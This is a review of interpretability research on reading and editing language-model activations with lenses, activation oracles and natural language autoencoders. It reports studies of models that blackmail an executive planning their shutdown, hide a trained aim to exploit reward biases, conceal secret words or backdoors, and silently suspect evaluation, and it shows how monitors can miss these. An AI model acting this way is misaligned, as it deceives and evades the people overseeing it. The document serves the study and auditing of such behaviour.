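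A forecast can also rely on correlations that play no part in the computation. Suppose that whenever a text is about Mars, later layers fetch "red" from some other position. A fitted map can learn to predict "red" from the "Mars" in this activation, even though changing the activation would not affect the answer and the derivative would therefore be zero. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for preferring derivatives to regression. The tuned lens is close to a probe, since it shows what an observer can infer from the activation, not what the rest of the model would do with it.

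On six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets. It also beat the other two lenses when computed from as few as ten texts. Through most of the model's depth it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that is not a defect in a tool for finding hidden steps. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. In his example, a text mentions Michael Jordan, and the model may look up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later.

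### Swapping one hidden word for another

A word in the lens could still be unused, so Gurnee and colleagues tested lens vectors by intervening on them. Let $V$ have the lens vectors of two words as its columns, and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the activation's coordinates along them, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr),$$

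with $\alpha = 1$ for an ordinary swap. An activation with coordinates 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" then gets 0.5 and 3, and everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Unlike an interchange intervention, the edit takes nothing from a second run.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" contains neither "spider" nor "8", but the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every position changes the model's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 factual questions with one hidden step, such swaps make the answer that fits the new word the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

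In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If these swaps worked because the lens vector for "ant" happens to contain some "6", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

A similar edit changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens had shown "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model wrote any of it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The adjective changed even though it comes before the rhyme, so "fight" was more than a prediction of the last word. A component that chooses the adjective also used it as an input.

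The lens can show words in a different language from the text. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### The word-aligned part and the rest

Lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the stream, so some combination of them can reproduce any activation. The combination is informative only if it uses few of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's word-aligned part is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This part never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

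To compare the word-aligned part with the rest, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The word-aligned part held a median of only 6–7% of each vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they made swaps with each part.

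They ran a similar comparison on 90 questions with a hidden step, obtaining a vector for each step by averaging over prompts that implied it in different ways. The word-aligned part held about 10–15% of the variance. The table gives success rates in Sonnet 4.5.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new word among the top five answers | Hidden step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
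| Word-aligned part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the researchers gave all edits the same length. The word-aligned part of the original vectors is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so the 59% and 5% results compare the two parts at equal lengths rather than in their usual proportions. A second experiment suggests that length doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what the thought was. Adding the word-aligned part of a concept's vector to the activations for the user's message often made the model name the concept. Adding the rest rarely did, even at several times the strength.

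The last row of the table is evidence that most of the influence of "the rest" passes through the word coordinates, because later layers can convert it into words. But this test also keeps the original word in place while the rest points to another concept, so it only shows which part prevails when they disagree. The rest could still contribute when they agree.

The two parts also respond differently to instructions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" moved up the lens's list, but a probe for Python code, with its word-aligned part removed, barely responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. For some other properties, such as past tense, the probe responded to a real example while the property's name stayed far down the lens's list. The model can therefore represent text as having a property without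 activating the property's name, or the reverse.

### Can many receivers use the same message?

In the spider example, the model used the hidden word for one purpose, finding the number of legs. A message is a broadcast only if many different receivers can use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same edit in prompts that require different facts. They replaced "France" with "China" in each of several prompts, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

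The full test on Sonnet 4.5 covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The right answer for the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month swaps sometimes worked, animal swaps rarely did, and number swaps failed in all 48. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer.

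Swaps tended to fail when the activation contained little of the original word's lens vector, as with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the word-aligned part and so not broadcast them in this form, or it may broadcast them along directions that the lens vectors for number tokens miss. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

With $\alpha = 2$, 101 of the 192 swaps succeeded. At this strength, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 become −2 and 5.5, values the model may never produce. The 25 additional successes show that receivers can respond to these directions, but they are weaker evidence about what happens in ordinary runs.

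The evidence for broadcast is good for countries, across four questions, but patchy elsewhere. Even for countries, the answers alone can't show that four receivers read the same vector. One component might instead read "China", convert it to another format, and pass the result to the components that find the capital or the language.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested the model's components directly. They fed single directions into the next MLP and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did, while the directions in which individual neurons write produced outputs no longer than random ones did. They also searched for attention heads that copy lens vectors strongly and keep them distinguishable from each other. Removing the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best cut the rate at which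 the model named an implanted thought from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the selected heads matter more for passing words along than for routine prediction.

Some of this evidence is circular. The lens selects directions with large effects on later outputs, and a direction that later components amplify and relay is more likely to have such effects. In their response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long argue that lens vectors could have unusually wide influence because of how the lens selects them, even if each has its influence by a different mechanism. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ostrow and colleagues later found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers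 and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A large response in the next MLP is therefore partly to be expected. This objection applies less to the France experiment, because a large average effect doesn't guarantee that a swapped country will produce the correct capital, language and continent.

### Readable in four tasks, used in two

Another experiment separates what one can read in an activation from what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues chose eight passages whose language was evident but never named, and gave Sonnet 4.5 four tasks with each:

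- name the language
- answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
- continue the passage
- say whether the passage switches to another language partway through

The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, but that name had a causal role in only two. The researchers tested this by swapping, for example, "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo as the author instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answers in these two tasks followed the swap in nearly every trial. In the other two tasks, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

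The model needs to know the language to continue in it, but it could get that information from the rest of the same activations, or directly from the passage, where the researchers had not made the swap. Whether the model uses the word also depends on the task, so a researcher who tested only the continuation would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

Sometimes the lens misses information that the model uses. In a text with lines of fixed width, the model must keep track of the number of characters to break lines in the right place. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number words didn't move the line break. When a question asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the question asked only for the first letter of the number,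 the same edit changed the answer from "F" to "S", although the model never wrote the number. The results were similar across eleven passages.

A broader test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position in the middle layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When this was done over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. The model remained almost as good at judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Its translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, which suggests that the written text held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to be in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks will need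 the word-aligned part.

A word can also have different functions at different depths. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France, and the researchers asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Over 63 such items, removing the implied word in later layers (75–92) made the model less likely to write it under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers (38–54) barely affected the model's ability to name the word, but when the model was asked for a different answer, it gave the implied one about five times as often. The early "France" seems to be an input to whatever suppresses the answer, while the late one is closer to an instruction to write it.

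### Reading what the model does not write

The same readings can help researchers investigate behaviour that the output doesn't explain. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of such words from the middle layers, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

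Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for part of this. The edit may stop the model from writing that the situation is a test, and the absence of those sentences could change what it writes next. He still expects some effect of the kind the study describes, because without the edit the model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

Another model had been trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this aim. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens found neither word in this model, and the Jacobian lens found neither on any prompt in a comparison model without the training. This is encouraging for a screening tool, though Nanda cautions that an objective implanted by narrow training may leave a clearer trace than one that arises naturally.

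If hidden reasoning uses the same words that the model would use when asked, then changing what it would say should change what it does. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task with a question that called for reflection, and trained it only on answers that discussed ethical principles. In later tests without the question, its average score for dishonesty in reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens vectors of 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. In a second test, which involved deceptive role-play, removing the vectors of such words reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda thinks that other theories could also have motivated this training, so its success supports the account only weakly. The removal results are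 more specific because they link most of the change on the first test to particular directions.

### Concepts without a token

The lens can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Sonnet 4.5, so the lens shows "black", and for "photosynthesis" it shows "phot". Some messages may not correspond to any word. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send a pointer to a position in the text, and no token means "the place eight words back". A ranked list of tokens also leaves out how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model has linked the number to the spider or to something else.

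The study includes two attempts to go beyond single tokens. The template lens covers about 12,700 words. For each word $w$, it averages the activations at the end of passages that stop just before $w$ would appear, and then computes

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is that average, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well on words of one to four tokens. But it learns which activations come before a word, as a probe would, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer.

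The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose whole phrases. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, it proposed "personal leverage over him". After a rescaling that evens out the directions, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, so most of the activation remained undescribed.

### Early layers and the cost of averaging

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average derivative is too crude to detect it this far from the output. An experiment that didn't rely on the lens suggests a change at this depth. The researchers replaced a country name with a blend of two, using 40 sentences and 16 pairs of countries. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it was usually close to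 the activation for one country or the other.

That makes the boundary less likely to be an artefact of the lens. Early layers can still pass messages that the lens would not show, because a component there can send something essential to another component without making any particular word more likely.

The average has drawbacks in the middle layers too. If a direction raises "red" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average derivative is zero, although the direction matters in every context. Derivatives also describe only small changes, whereas a swap may be large. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues found that effects over short distances and from few positions dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words at some positions.

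The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, addresses the mixing of contexts. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and adds up the eight resulting matrices with weights that can be negative. The weights are fitted on tasks with a known hidden step so that the lens displays that step. For a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, for example, it should display "heart". The result is again one matrix per layer. But because the weights are fitted to display hidden steps, finding such steps is less surprising than it was with the original lens, and causal tests become more important.

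Petrowitsch and colleagues applied both lenses to the different problem of finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. They compared models' weights before and after training planted a backdoor, and translated the main differences into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the word that named the backdoor higher within single layers than the logit lens did. It rarely improved the ranking over all layers combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings and put a word for the backdoor in its top ten in 11. The researchers needed to know the word in advance to score the methods, but a real investigator would have to recognise it in the list.

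### Is the word-aligned part a workspace?

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the word-aligned part has a similar function in a language model. They don't claim that models reproduce the whole architecture the theory describes, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

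Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they find strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but want more evidence, because a collection of separately useful directions could produce many of the same results. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as the theory says it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that such modules exist in the model.

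The stronger claims are hard to test, as the question of capacity shows. Around 25 lens vectors are typically active at one position. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, point out that this is far above most estimates of human working memory, but that several vectors may describe a single idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at a position across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Butlin and his co-authors object that the count is too low because it misses concepts without a token. They also note that nobody has yet explained how information gets into the word-aligned part.

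Even the weakest claim helps us interpret messages, because it identifies a set of directions where a message's name often also describes what its receivers respond to. How far a result about countries should generalize depends partly on whether those directions form one channel or many.

### Results on another model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 texts. Their tests with several languages and with misspelled words reproduced the original findings on both reading and changing hidden steps. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named when asked to choose something. The division into early, middle and late layers was less clean than in Claude.

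On questions with a hidden step, swapping the hidden word changed the answer, but swapping the answers directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are simply related. Swapping "France" may then work largely because it also shifts "Paris". The layer comparison on Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this explanation for that model, but it would have to be repeated for each new model. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers a public demonstration of the spider question on a Qwen model.

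Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and odd line breaks. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. However, the researchers had picked prompts on which the tokens were prominent, and they haven't ruled out that the edit simply damages the model. If English-language models have a similar message, a lens limited to single tokens would have no token to show it, so the pattern might have stayed hidden in Claude.

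## Can a second model translate a message into sentences?

Unlike a lens, which gives a list of words, a language model can write whole sentences, so researchers have tried giving one model an activation from another and prompting it to describe the activation. This second model is a receiver that the network under study was not trained to produce activations for, and it may use the activation quite differently from the layers that normally receive it.

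### From untrained readers to Activation Oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use ordinary models without further training. They insert an activation into a model's run, either in place of a token's embedding or at an intermediate layer, and prompt the model to describe its content. This works only if the model can interpret a vector in an unusual place. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on questions about short texts, using only the activation at each text's last token. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE scored 0.12. LatentQA and the Activation Oracle, which train the describing model, scored 0.48 and 0.42.

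LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, mostly about the hidden instructions (the system prompt) that a chat assistant had received. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in December 2025. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder:

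$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so activations from any layer arrive at a comparable strength. It also discards the activation's original length. The oracle gets the same input from (3, 4) as from (30, 40), even if the original receiver responds differently to them.

The training set has about a million examples of three types:

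- questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests for the tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on information that the text didn't contain. Some models had learned in fine-tuning to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. With models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on all four main tasks, and on three it also matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text.

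Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about fictional people, with a prompt that gave only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, up from about 5% without training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle, which they did not train to express uncertainty, often guesses wrongly.

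### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector $\hat{h}$. If $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, the text must have carried much of the information in $h$.

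Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives $h$ in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It processes the text and applies a fitted linear map, plus a constant, to its own last activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

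where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received such a vector as an input token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This usually brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

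The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser samples descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its earlier way of writing. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. On five tests where the developers knew what the activation should contain, the descriptions still became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On a classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

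The autoencoders also helped with real investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The developers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

In a more controlled test, automated auditors investigated a model that had learned to exploit the biases of its scoring system and hide that it did so. Auditors with an autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools.

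Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so in writing. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed this suspicion in writing. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

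### What changes when the receiver is new

The heads and MLPs in later layers of the original model each read particular directions of $h$, whereas the verbaliser takes $h$ as input in place of a word and processes it with a whole network that has learned to extract whatever helps rebuild it. The description may therefore include information that no later component of the original model uses, such as the number of dates in the vector (2, 1, 5).

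A description may also omit information that a receiver uses. The reward depends on squared distance, so a component with 5% of the variance can add at most about 0.05 to the score, however much the rest of the model relies on it. The word-aligned part of a concept's vector is typically about that size, even though it influences the model's answers, so a description could leave it out and still score 0.7.

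The verbaliser may also fill gaps with guesses based on its own knowledge of the world. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that existing tests of verbalisers can be solved from the original text alone, and that verbalisers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the other model's. The reconstructor can't rule this out, because it is also a new receiver, trained alongside the verbaliser.

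### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

Denamganaï analyses autoencoders as referential games, a descendant of Lewis's signalling games in which a speaker describes something and a listener must act on the description. Training is a reconstruction game, so the reconstructor has to rebuild one activation but never has to reject an alternative. People who use the descriptions to monitor a model have to decide which of several accounts of it is true, and training never rewards the verbaliser for helping them do this.

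The central argument uses a relabelling $\sigma$, which maps every text to another text so that no two texts end up the same. Let $V$ be the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. Suppose a new verbaliser writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the old one wrote $z$, and a new reconstructor undoes the relabelling before it does anything else. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V,$$

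so every reconstruction score stays the same. If $\sigma$ swaps "trademark" and "copyright", the new verbaliser writes that the user asked about copyright when the question was about trademarks. The reconstructor swaps the words back and produces the same vector as before, but a human reader comes away with a false belief. No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what the reader takes them to mean. Lewis's two-signal game has the same freedom.

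The proof shows that misleading pairs can exist, but not that training produces them. The warm start teaches both models ordinary English, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and usefulness might go together among the autoencoders people train. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that training for reconstruction does little to make the descriptions true. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions, and its final reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard autoencoder's. Reinforcement learning had also made the standard autoencoder's claims less plausible, lowering its figure from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

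Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reach a similar conclusion without any relabelling. In their hypothetical example, a description first lists words that a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then identifies the state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, might barely change the score. But a receiver-based interpretation has to explain what the rest of the model does with the activation, and only the second part addresses that.

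### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A separate model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to pick the true account using only a description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

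Some rivals give themselves away by their wording. Denamganaï therefore ran the judge again with descriptions from the wrong conversations, which gave a floor, and reported the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covered. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals, with a floor of 56.3%, so the gain was

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%.$$

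The table shows the gains for the same judge with different evidence. Denamganaï ran the oracle only on Gemma, because nobody had released one for this Qwen model.

| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| The autoencoder's description | 12% | about 25% |
| The Activation Oracle's answer | – | 19% |
| The logit lens's words | at most 7% | at most 7% |

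Results were much better when the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. Almost all the monitors that used Qwen's descriptions or activations then gained 58–74%. The descriptions can identify a conversation but contain little that distinguishes "trademark" from "copyright" within it. Chalnev, who independently invented a similar autoencoder, had noticed the same contrast. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes did better at classifying the same activations.

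The verbaliser accounts for only part of the low gains. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not contain the detail in question. A linear probe on Qwen's activations, trained to predict the overall content of a conversation, gained only 17%, and 5% when Denamganaï reworded the true account. The description can't contain more information about a conversation than the activation does, and the activation can't contain more than the conversation, so for facts that anyone can check in the text, the text will always be at least as informative.

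The oracle's 19% also reflects one rather unfavourable use of it. Denamganaï asked it generically to describe the text, without showing it the accounts, and used activations from a layer it had not been trained on. An oracle might do better if it were asked a question about each account.

### Did a hint cause the answer?

Some questions about a model can't be answered from the conversation alone. In a second test, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some prompts, the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint. In others, it chose that option even without the hint. Because the model chooses the hinted option in both cases, the two kinds of prompt can be told apart only by running the model without the hint.

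A linear probe could distinguish the two cases just before the answer. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor gained more than 8% from them, and the logit lens and the oracle did no better.

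This result is stronger evidence against the translation than the first test, because the information was in the activation. But the test covers only one position, and a description of an earlier token might have mentioned the hint. The probe also shows only that the cause of the answer can be decoded there, not that later layers use it. If they don't, leaving it out of the description matters to an auditor but isn't a flaw in an account of what the message does.

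### Do the two models share a private code?

Two models trained together can develop a code that other readers don't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the models had relied on a code that depended on exact wording or order, the score would have fallen further.

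Denamganaï tested whether each model's descriptions relied on private conventions by also giving them to the other model's reconstructor. To see which account a description matches, one can compare the vector a reconstructor produces for the description with the vector it produces for each account. Gemma's reconstructor gained as much from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did (18% in both cases), so the Qwen pair showed no sign of a private code. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions. But this advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. Private conventions can't be the main reason for the poor results, since both pairs did poorly at distinguishing true accounts from false ones.

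Arithmetic on activations also gives direct evidence that the words track directions in the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations for single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across four models, 80–87% of descriptions contained the word that completed the analogy ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word. In cases where the activation for the third word ("woman") never produced the answer on its own, the answer still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions, so simple association doesn't explain the result.

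Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The verbaliser was trained only on ordinary activations, but its descriptions of these differences revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. This result makes wholesale relabelling implausible for the released autoencoders. It is consistent with Denamganaï's results if the verbaliser is good at naming a prominent concept but much worse at describing the details of a longer text.

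### Invented details

Many of the details in a description are false. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about the names and quotations in it, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

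The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether the claims in a description are true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor favors claims close to the right region of the vector space, and that true claims do better because they tend to be closest.

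Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly by adding a judge model that checked each claim against the text. Using this reward for a short phase at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the standard autoencoder named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, whereas the one rewarded for accuracy throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting".

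Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from an activation, with rewards for preserving the gist, the details, and any names and numbers. A separate model then answered questions using only the reconstructed text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score reached 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The rewards also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from under 1% to 28%. With this approach, the translation aims to recover the text that the original model read. Even a perfect translation would leave open what that model does with the text.

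### Blind spots

A describing model can also learn to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it, and trained a new oracle on each model's activations. Each oracle became worse at naming its own model's secret word.

The effect was clearest for models fine-tuned only on the guessing game. An oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with other secrets did so in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret did so in only 35%. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the information was present but did not appear in the answer. The gap was smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret.

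If such an oracle doesn't mention the secret when asked about the model, an auditor could easily conclude that the model has none. It may therefore be a mistake to train a reader on the suspected model without checking it against an independently trained reader.

### More layers, more positions and longer training

The standard autoencoder describes the activation from one layer at one position. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, together with a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. This change, combined with the short phase of rewards for truth, improved results on most of their tests.

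A better reconstruction can come with a less useful description in practice as well as in principle. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became less likely to name a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems and less useful for dating a piece of prose.

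Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused an error. Neither the new inputs nor longer training helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe found such information in two other models, so at least in that task the description left out information that the activations contained.

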